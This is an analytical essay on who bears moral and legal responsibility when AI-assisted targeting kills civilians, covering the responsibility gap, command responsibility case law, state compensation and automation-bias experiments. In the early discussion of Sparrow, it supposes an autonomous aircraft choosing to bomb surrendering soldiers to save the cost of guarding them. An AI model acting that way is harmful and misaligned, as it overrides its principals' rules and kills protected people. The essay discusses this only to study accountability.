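Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, an operating manual passes control of a machine from the maker to the users by telling them what the machine will do.

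He argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of its normal operation.

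Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument goes like this:

1. A side can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The enemy deserves that much respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
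2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers about the risk, or if the machine made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

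Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders do not fully control them, but who understand too little to deserve punishment. He thinks it would be unfair for an army to simply decide to blame the commanding officer.

### What survives when a human approves each target

Both arguments concern machines that learn or choose for themselves, so they apply much less directly to a system that only recommends targets, especially if the supplier froze the model before delivery. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision avoids the problem he raises in the "short-to-medium term", but he expects the speed of combat to eventually remove humans from the decision.

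He also saw that a version of the problem would remain. In his example, a fighter pilot relies on software that turns radar data into icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot fires at the wrong aircraft. The pilot could have chosen not to fire but did not know the icon was wrong, and so meets only half of Matthias's test.

The same is true of an officer who trusts a human analyst. But an inquiry can ask the analyst why she thought the building was military, and may find that she was careless. If software made the identification, the inquiry has to question the people who trained it, tested it and supplied its data. They may have done that work years earlier without considering this building.

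Matthias doubts that human checking can solve the problem. Using the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Armies do buy targeting software partly because they have too few analysts, but checking an answer can take far less time than finding it. An analyst might need a week to find one rocket store among 5,000 buildings but only 15 minutes to confirm that the software had found it, and her commander decides whether she has that time.

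The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* objects that officers who approve AI-generated targets endorse recommendations "whose premises they cannot inspect". Officers may be unable to inspect the model's inner workings, but they can often check the target without understanding the model, just as a customs inspector can open a suitcase without knowing how a sniffer dog recognizes a drug. If an officer lacks the means to check, such as a recent image, other people usually created that situation, and an inquiry can ask them why.

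### Known and unknown risks

One reply to the gap argument is that a commander can accept a known risk. Sparrow grants that armies treat artillery this way, holding the officer who orders the fire responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. On this reasoning, the general who approved strikes on 60 houses can answer for the six or so likely mistakes without knowing in advance which they would be.

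West (2024) similarly argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient. In her view, the main task is to give commanders the predictability, training and discipline they need to rely on AI.

That reply holds only if someone has measured the risk and the commander was free to refuse it. If the system was tested in open country but is used in a city, the measured error rate is a poor guide to the risk. If the defense ministry bought the system and headquarters ordered its use, the commander had little say in accepting the risk, and the people who made those decisions should answer for them too.

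If nobody can predict what a system will do, the wrongful act may be the decision to use it. A man who opens a tiger's cage in a park cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know whom it would attack. The decision to use a system near civilians becomes worse as the system becomes less predictable.

These replies leave a much smaller gap. Either a system is predictable enough for someone to accept the risk, or someone was wrong to use it. In the remaining cases, people tested a system well, used it carefully and were unlucky. Nobody deserves blame for those cases, but the same is true of some artillery accidents. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, and he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

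### The problem of many hands

Organizations could lose track of responsibility long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a decision. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly and knowingly, and he rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole.

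Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains that describing a failure narrowly helps identify who is responsible for it. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from a huge oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the case of the furniture workshop, "Whose job was it to review the record after the enemy moved out?" is easier to answer than "Who killed the nine workers?" If it was nobody's job, an inquiry can ask who should have assigned it.

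Thompson also thinks officials should answer for the kinds of failure they could have expected, even if they could not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake. Out-of-date records and hurried reviews are examples.

He criticizes the commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks for avoiding individual blame. The commission wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", but did not identify who had failed to share it. Readers who wanted to prevent the next failure could not tell whose job to change. He also observes that once a leader publicly "takes responsibility", people often stop looking for anyone else at fault.

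Ordinary bureaucracies also have this problem, so AI did not create it, but AI can make it worse. It adds people outside the armed forces, such as a supplier's engineers, and a step that nobody can question as they would question an official. Thompson concedes that even in human organizations the harm can be greater than the sum of the individual faults.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, the blame may still fall on one of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person operating a complex system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

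In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the core, but they had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading they used was wrong. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

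Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they put the aircraft into a stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. French investigators listed a combination of causes, while American news outlets focused on the pilots.

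She argues that the operators and pilots received far more blame than their share of control could justify, not that they did nothing wrong. As a counterexample, she gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after technicians typed commands in a rapid sequence that its software handled wrongly. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless patients reported pain. Investigators had worked on it for months by the time the accidents became public, and the press blamed the computer.

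The contrast suggests that people blame operators most readily when the operators seem to have had a chance to intervene and the public wants a quick answer. An officer who approves targets is in that position. If she had 20 seconds and one image, her formal approval added almost no control over the strike, but it still looks like proof that she could have stopped it, so she can be blamed.

Elish chose a few civilian accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often the pattern occurs. Only the record of actual strikes can show whether armed forces treat their operators this way.

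### Duties from design to use

Defenders of shared responsibility would also hold people earlier in the process responsible, not just the last person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on that person draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. She describes models of human control that cover a system's whole life, from research to retirement.

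Applied to targeting software, such a model might assign duties like these. The failures are invented.

| Stage | Duty | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tell buyers where the model is unreliable | The engineers do not mention that they had few images of towns |
| Purchase | Refuse a system that lacks relevant tests | An official relies on the supplier's demonstration |
| Testing | Test the software and its users together, at a realistic pace | The testers measure only the software |
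| Data upkeep | Recheck every record by a set date | Nobody removes old records |
| Command | Allow enough time for checks | The daily target leaves two minutes per building |
| Use | Look for independent evidence, and refuse if there is none | An officer approves from the summary |

This approach measures a person's distance from their own decision rather than from the strike. An engineer may be two years and 5,000 kilometers from a strike, but she decided what to leave out of the user guide. She can answer for that decision without knowing anything about the building that the bomb hit.

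The divisions are not exact. Bode argues that people and machines share the ability to act, and that nobody can understand this by studying them separately. An officer who is careful with paper files may be careless with a screen that shows a confidence score of 97%. Elish found a similar weakness in aviation, where regulators certify an autopilot as software although in practice it works with a crew. The testing duty in the table therefore includes the users.

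Dividing the work also creates gaps between the jobs. Thompson proposes naming overseers who must monitor how the whole organization works and change it, or recommend changes, when they find a weakness. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but if the overseers fail, it is clear who should answer for it.

### When the state answers and pays

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they break international law, it must make reparations. The victims' claim does not depend on convicting any individual, which removes one of the worst effects of the responsibility gap.

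However, state responsibility covers only unlawful acts. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable for harm that is lawful but unintended, no matter how many civilians suffer. If a government's officers made a reasonable mistake, or the civilian deaths were proportionate to the military gain, the government owes the victims' families nothing under this rule.

Crootof's proposed remedy borrows from tort law, the part of domestic law that lets people claim compensation for an injury without anyone going to prison. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, first developed the idea for autonomous weapons. She argued that these weapons would inevitably commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody could or should then be criminally liable. The state would be accountable instead. Her later proposal, which would also make states pay for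 civilian harm from lawful attacks, works equally well for decision support because the claim depends on the harm, not on whether a person or a machine picked the target.

Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, also questions why lawful harm should create no duty to provide a remedy. He sees a second problem in the procedure, because claims under the law of war usually pass between governments, whereas human rights law and investment law let the injured person bring the claim and receive the money. A war torts system would need to decide who could claim, which body would hear the claims, and how much proof it could expect from a family whose house has been destroyed.

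Payment alone may not make anyone more careful. At $20,000 for each of the nine furniture workers, a state would pay $180,000, which is less than many guided missiles cost. Thompson objects that holding only the organization responsible either treats all its members as equally to blame or excuses them all. Relatives also don't learn from a payment why the strike happened, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. So the state should pay promptly, without waiting to identify a culprit, and an inquiry should still look for individual failures.

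### Five people, each 20 percent at fault

Suppose an air force bombs a warehouse that its software has identified as a rocket store. The warehouse holds flour, and the bomb kills 14 people who are queuing for it. An inquiry finds five failures:

- An engineer at the supplier knew that the model confused food depots with weapons stores, and did not tell the buyer.
- A procurement official canceled the urban trials to meet a delivery date.
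- A data manager received a list of food depots from an aid agency and left it unloaded for six weeks.
- A colonel gave one reviewing officer 100 targets in a ten-hour shift, or six minutes each.
- The reviewing officer, a captain, approved the warehouse in one minute without opening that morning's image, which showed the queue.

Any of the five could have prevented the strike by doing the job properly. The inquiry assigns each of them 20 percent of the fault.

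Percentages are useful for dividing compensation. If the families are owed $1 million, five equal shares come to $200,000 each. If the inquiry later finds three more people equally at fault, each share falls to $125,000. Blame does not shrink in the same way. The engineer hid the same defect whether four other people failed or seven, and the captain's carelessness does not make her silence more forgivable. Equal shares also count concealing a known defect the same as being slow to load a file.

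On this reasoning, five people are answerable, each for a whole failure. But the air force could easily end up holding none of them responsible. If it punishes only someone who was mainly at fault, nobody with 20 percent of the blame will be punished. The data manager, like the database analyst in the workshop case, may have broken no duty if nobody had assigned her one.

The five also answer to different bodies. The engineer works for a company, the official for a ministry and the data manager for an intelligence agency. A military inquiry with authority only over the unit would cover only the colonel and the captain who clicked. Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations with binding access to evidence, modeled on those in aviation. These would help only if that access extended to the company, the ministry and the agency.

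Thompson's overseer would be a sixth person to question. The overseer should have found out, before the strike, that the official was relying on the captain to catch the software's mistakes while the captain assumed someone had tested it.

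## Whether the law can reach a distant commander

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under his or her effective control, even if the superior was far away and ordered nothing. The doctrine would often fail to reach a general after an AI-assisted strike on the wrong building, mainly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, not because of the general's distance. A subordinate who honestly believed an incorrect computer output usually has not committed one.

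### The Yamashita case

In February and March 1945, Japanese troops massacred civilians throughout Manila. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's army in the Philippines, had his headquarters in the mountains about 200 kilometers to the north. His lawyers argued that he had ordered his forces out of the city, that American attacks had cut his communications, and that he knew nothing of the killings. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death.

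In February 1946, the US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try Yamashita. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that a commander has to take the measures within his power to control his troops. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army, and that the United States was now condemning him for losing it.

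The commission never made clear whether it thought Yamashita knew about the massacres, so some lawyers read the case as making a commander guilty simply because of his position. Later courts have not gone that far. In 1971 the US Army tried Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The judge told the panel of officers that Medina could be held responsible for his men's crimes only if he actually knew about them, and they acquitted him.

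### What the treaties require

*Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, put the commander's duty into written law. Under article 87, states must require commanders to teach their subordinates the rules, prevent breaches, and report or punish those that occur. Article 86(2) makes superiors responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The ICRC traces this rule to the trials after the Second World War.

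The Rome Statute, the 1998 founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), has separate tests for military commanders and other superiors. Writers on military AI sometimes apply the military test to both groups.

| | Article 28(a) | Article 28(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A military commander or a "person effectively acting as a military commander" | Any other superior, such as most ministers |
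| Mental element | "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | "either knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Link to the superior's work | No separate requirement | The crimes had to do with work under the superior's "effective responsibility and control" |
| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them for prosecution | The same |

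Neither the United States nor Israel has joined either treaty, although the ICC claims the power to try their nationals for crimes on a member state's territory. Most war crimes cases would go to national courts anyway, and their rules vary. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides for lawyers in this field, found that at least 16 of the ICC's then 123 member states had put all or many of article 28(a)'s requirements into their own law, and that at least 50 others had some provisions for punishing commanders.

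### Control, knowledge and the power to act

Judges in the Čelebići case defined control as a superior's material ability to prevent crimes or punish the people who committed them. The case is named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, in 1998, although he argued that he had no formal authority over the guards. The tribunal acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because he did not command the camp.

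Under this test, a colonel who can order target analysts to stop work has effective control over them, but a lawyer who only advises does not. An engineer at the software company may influence every target on the list and still have no power over the analysts. A commander usually doesn't control an allied country's intelligence cell either, even if that cell supplied the recommendation.

In the 2001 appeal in the same case, the judges limited what a superior has to know. They held that a superior must have had information that gave notice of possible crimes, and that failing to collect such information was not a crime in itself. The information could be quite general, so a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent, or have been drinking before a mission, may have enough reason to look further.

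The ICC's "should have known" standard is probably stricter. In 2009, pre-trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba read it as requiring military commanders to take steps to find out what their forces were doing. The trial judges later found that Bemba did know, so they did not need to apply this reading.

Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement. In 2002 he sent fighters into the neighboring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup, and they murdered, raped and robbed civilians. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 as a person effectively acting as a military commander and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. He had set up an inquiry, and his movement had put several soldiers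 on trial. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what he might have done.

Distance can therefore help a defendant only to the extent that it limited what he could do. Bemba would have needed foreign cooperation to find witnesses, but a general whose headquarters runs a targeting system can suspend it with one message and read its logs the same afternoon. The general may still find it as hard as Bemba did to learn who died in a building in enemy territory.

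Article 28 also requires the crimes to have happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The Čelebići trial judges had rejected causation as a general requirement, since a failure to punish cannot cause a crime that has already happened. In Bemba's case, the pre-trial judges thought it was enough that the failure made the crimes more likely. The appeal judges acquitted him without settling the matter.

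### Why a minister is harder to reach

Suppose a colonel and a defense minister both receive a 90-page monthly report. Page 61 notes that an analyst has twice certified family homes as arms depots, knowing they were not. Neither reads that far, and the analyst does it again. The colonel should have known, because checking on the analyst was part of the job. The minister did not know, and it is hard to show that she "consciously disregarded" a page she never saw. The case against her would be stronger if an aide had shown her page 61 and she had told him to drop the subject.

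The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* describes the civilian test as "a higher standard for civilian superiors", meaning one that is harder for the prosecution to meet. So when a government announces that a minister takes responsibility for its AI-assisted strikes, it names someone who would be harder to convict at the ICC than the colonel. Article 27 gives her no immunity for holding office, but she benefits from the higher test and the extra requirement about her area of control.

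Ministers who run military operations may lose that advantage. A minister who personally approves strikes could count as effectively acting as a military commander, as Bemba did, and would then answer for crimes she should have known about. The US Secretary of Defense is in the operational chain of command and may have to approve strikes with high expected civilian harm, so a prosecutor would have a good argument for applying the military test to the Secretary.

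### When nobody below has committed a crime

At the ICC, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, and article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under article 32, a mistake of fact is a defense if it removes the mental element of the crime. In the furniture workshop case, the analyst, the commander and the crew all made such a mistake. Since no subordinate committed a crime, the general can't be held liable under command responsibility, however badly the general ran the headquarters.

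Software cannot take the place of the subordinate whose crime makes a commander liable. Article 28 concerns crimes by "forces" or "subordinates", and one of the superior's duties is to refer the matter for prosecution. Nobody can prosecute a program, and a program has no intent that a court could examine. As a result, a more convincing software error gives the operator a better defense, which also protects everyone above the operator in the chain of command.

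An operator who sees children in the yard and approves the strike anyway cannot claim the protection by pointing to the software's label. Honest belief also becomes less plausible after several similar mistakes. But a court would need evidence of what that operator knew, and a general's carelessness about the system as a whole is not such evidence.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks this result is less troubling than critics of autonomous weapons suggest. In a 2023 article he pointed out that a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He calls such events "non-criminal accidents" and argues that an accountability gap matters only if machines make it larger than it already is with soldiers. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers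 do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), replied that nobody can make this comparison cleanly, because armed forces publish few figures on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors cause each other. For example, people choose and label the training data, the model produces a wrong target, and a hurried analyst accepts it. Bo argues that calling the outcome a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system, and that criminal law should adapt to such failures instead of treating them as unavoidable.

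Heller describes the present law correctly, and a rule that made every honest mistake a war crime would be unjust. But his examples involve single soldiers and single weapons. If a headquarters approves hundreds of targets a week suggested by a model it never tested in cities, each analyst may make an honest mistake even though the decision to work that way was careless. Bo's reply is persuasive in this kind of case.

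She is less specific about the remedy, but she expects prosecutors to shift their focus from people who actively commit crimes to those who fail to supervise or stop a system, and from intent to foreseeable risk. On causation, she thinks courts will ask what developers and users could foresee, which may be impossible to establish for an opaque model. These are forecasts, and Bo had found no prosecution anywhere for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system.

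### The duty to verify a target

Under article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every feasible step to check that the target is military. This duty falls on them directly, whether or not a subordinate has committed a crime. A commander who signs the target list decides on the attack, and the staff who prepare the list arguably plan the attack.

The treaty does not specify how senior these people must be. Switzerland feared that the wording would burden junior officers with their superiors' duties, so when it ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that the precautions in article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level and above. A battalion has several hundred soldiers and is usually led by a lieutenant colonel. Switzerland later withdrew the declaration, and its entry in the Dutch Treaty Database no longer has such a limit. The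 limit would have made clear that senior officers carried the duty, but it would have excused the captain at the screen who was best placed to notice a mistake. Without the limit, the duty can cover both.

States have been more united in insisting that judges avoid hindsight. Germany declared that a person's decision must be judged on "all information available to him at the relevant time". The Netherlands, Spain and New Zealand made similar statements. Trabucco and Larsen trace the idea to General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that his decision was reasonable given what he knew. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test to proportionality in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked what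 "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected.

With AI, much depends on what "available" means. If the file holds a recent image that the software did not display, a court could decide that the commander had it, or that no reasonable person would have found it in time. The commander's knowledge of the software also matters. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard of a reasonable commander. If an official withholds the test results, that helps to excuse the commander but counts against the official.

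But a breach of article 57 is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute has no offense of failing to verify a target. As the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains, a commander can violate the law of war without meeting the ICC's definition of any crime. The state may then owe compensation, and the army may discipline the commander, but the ICC could not convict.

### Ordering, aiding and recklessness

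A distant superior can also be guilty through his or her own acts. Under article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who orders a crime, or helps with it for the purpose of making it easier, is responsible if the crime occurs or someone attempts it. A superior can also commit a crime through an innocent person. If a colonel on another continent knows that a building is a clinic but labels it a command post and sends it as a target to an unsuspecting crew, neither the crew's honest mistake nor the distance protects the colonel.

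All of these routes work well against a superior who wants civilians to die or knows that they will, but poorly against one who takes a bad risk. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and accepting it, rather than failing to see it, which is negligence.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". Under the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, that word includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the judges in Galić's trial agreed. Under the ICC's narrower wording, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the ICC's appeal judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, interpreted the quoted phrase as virtual certainty. Bo also cites a 2008 ICC decision that required direct intent for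 attacks on civilians.

AI-generated lists sharpen this dispute because a superior may approve many targets with a known error rate. The general who approved strikes on 60 houses, each with a 10 percent chance of being the wrong house, accepted a risk for any one house, which is recklessness at most. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 houses are right is 0.9 to the 60th power, or about 0.2 percent, so at least one strike was almost certain (about 99.8 percent) to hit the wrong house.

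A prosecutor could argue that this is virtual certainty. The defense would answer that the general meant every strike for fighters, and that knowing some strikes will go wrong is different from directing an attack at civilians. The defense probably has the better argument under the ICC's present case law, since the prosecutor's reasoning could make a criminal of any commander who fights a long enough war with imperfect intelligence. The defense is weaker if the general could have halved the error rate with a day of checking and chose not to.

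### Dereliction of duty

Military law can punish carelessness without proof of a war crime. Under article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members are guilty of dereliction if they knew or reasonably should have known their duties and failed to perform them, either willfully or through neglect. The prosecution does not have to prove a subordinate's crime or any intent to hurt civilians. A colonel who was ordered to read a system's test results before using it in a town, but used it without reading them, could be guilty even if every bomb hit a lawful target.

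This fits the usual targeting mistake much better than the law of war crimes does. It can also apply to a distant commander, because the duty may be to write a procedure or review a test months before any strike. But somebody must have assigned the duty, and the failure must involve more than ineptitude.

The penalties for dereliction of duty through neglect are modest compared with those for war crimes. Under the 2019 edition of the US Manual for Courts-Martial, the offense carried at most three months' confinement, or 18 months if it caused death or serious injury. Commanders in the same armed force have also traditionally held most of the authority to bring charges. The offense can apply to officers as senior as the highest-ranking general, but not to a civilian defense secretary.

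### The proposal to treat software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close the gap by adapting the existing rules to treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". A commander must train human subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to respect distinction and proportionality, and correcting its errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Since disciplining a program makes no sense, punishment would fall on the people responsible for it.

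They would apply the "should have known" standard to these duties and count developers and procurement officers as commanders, along with officers in the field. Someone who knowingly used a system with foreseeable dangers could also be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove fault. They argue that serious crimes should require fault, and that strict liability would need new treaties at a time when governments are reluctant to accept limits. Reopening the Geneva Conventions might also weaken them. These are good reasons to work with existing law, but existing law supports their proposal less than they suggest.

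Calling software a subordinate does not meet the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no agency or intent. If the program cannot commit a war crime and the operator was honestly mistaken, the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Judges would have to drop that requirement, which would create a new rule. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and a defendant would ask for the same restraint in interpreting command responsibility.

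The argument is also doubtful for civilians. Most developers and many procurement officials are not military commanders, so if article 28 applied to them at all, it would be through article 28(b), under which negligence is not enough for liability. Many would also fail the test of effective control, because an engineer cannot discipline the analysts who use the program.

Scharf and Bazzy base their argument about accessories on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga did not carry out the killings, but he supplied weapons to the attackers. They see his conviction as a model for prosecuting people who contribute to a dangerous system. But the attackers were a group of people with a criminal purpose, and the court found that Katanga knew of it. Software cannot form such a group, and an engineer who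 supplies a careless targeting office has not joined one.

The idea is more useful as a draft for new legislation. A parliament could make it an offense for a commander or senior official to deploy a targeting system without adequate testing, or to keep using it after clear warnings, if civilians die as a result. The offense would not depend on a subordinate's crime or require the law to treat software as a soldier. It would still require proof of personal fault, which Scharf and Bazzy rightly want to keep.

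### An analyst, a colonel and a minister

Suppose a minister approves an air force's use of software to find militia headquarters. A year later, the software marks a printing works as a headquarters, an analyst confirms the target, and a colonel approves it along with 49 others. The works prints schoolbooks, and the bombing kills 11 employees. Suppose also that the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction.

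| What they knew | Analyst | Colonel | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three believed the software, and nobody had warned them | No war crime | No war crime, but perhaps a breach of article 57 | No war crime |
| The analyst knew it was a printing works. The colonel had ignored two complaints that she falsified checks | Probably guilty of a war crime | Probably guilty under article 28(a) | Not guilty unless she knew or ignored clear information |
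| The analyst was honest. The colonel and minister had both read that 30 percent of the software's headquarters were wrong | No war crime | No command responsibility. Recklessness is disputed, and dereliction is possible | No command responsibility, and military discipline does not apply |

Command responsibility was designed for the second case. The complaints put the colonel on notice, much as a warning about drunken soldiers would, and he could have removed the analyst. It would not matter if he worked 3,000 kilometers from her desk. To hold the minister responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that the complaints reached her in a clear form and that she had effective authority over the unit.

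In the third case, the colonel could expect about 15 of the 50 targets to be wrong. He may well deserve more blame than he did in the second case, where he missed one dishonest analyst, but he is harder to convict of a war crime. If his orders required extra checks in towns and he skipped them, a court-martial under rules like the American ones could punish him for that. If the minister had dropped that requirement to speed up the campaign, the colonel would not have broken an order. The minister would have made the most important decision, but a prosecutor would have to show she knew that civilians would die, because knowing that they might die would not be enough to convict her.

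## Whether human approval adds independent judgment

An analyst who honestly believed a wrong recommendation usually has a defense in criminal law, so the threat of punishment does little to prevent such mistakes. Civilians depend more on the analyst noticing that a recommendation is wrong before approving the target. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people use machine advice, but until recently they seldom tested soldiers.

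People can err by accepting a machine's advice unchecked (automation bias) or by rejecting it, sometimes despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

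Automation bias can cause errors of commission or omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the furniture workshop because the software ranked it third. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. If the software does not show that a school has opened next door, a reviewer who relies on it may never ask. Experiments have mostly tested errors of commission, because it is easier to give people wrong advice than to measure what they didn't think to check.

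### What different catch rates would mean

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the 100 errors, they approve 70 wrong targets. The table shows the results for different catch rates. All the figures are hypothetical and assume that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of all approved targets |
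|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

A reviewer can catch 30 percent of the wrong targets without using any judgment. If a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 wrong ones, an officer who rejects 30 percent of the list at random will, on average, stop 30 wrong targets and reject 270 correct ones. This reduces the number of strikes, but 70 of the 700 targets she approves are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 percent. Reviewers add independent judgment only if they reject wrong targets at a higher rate than correct ones.

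The number of targets matters as much as the catch rate. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At the error and catch rates above, the first would produce seven wrong approvals a year and the second nearly 1,280.

More accurate software makes fewer errors, but it may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 10 percent of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, they approve 70 wrong targets. If the error rate falls to 5 percent and the catch rate to 10 percent, they approve 45. If the error rate falls only to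 8 percent with the same drop in the catch rate, they approve 72.

### Random advice about killing

Researchers worried about human review of targeting advice well before the current systems existed. In 2004, the engineer Mary Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decisions, such as redirecting missiles in flight. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites her for the concern that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

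*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people change their minds about a lethal strike. Participants saw eight gray images of possible drone targets, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

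The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent after the robot disagreed. It made little difference whether the robot had a human face or was a plain machine that displayed text.

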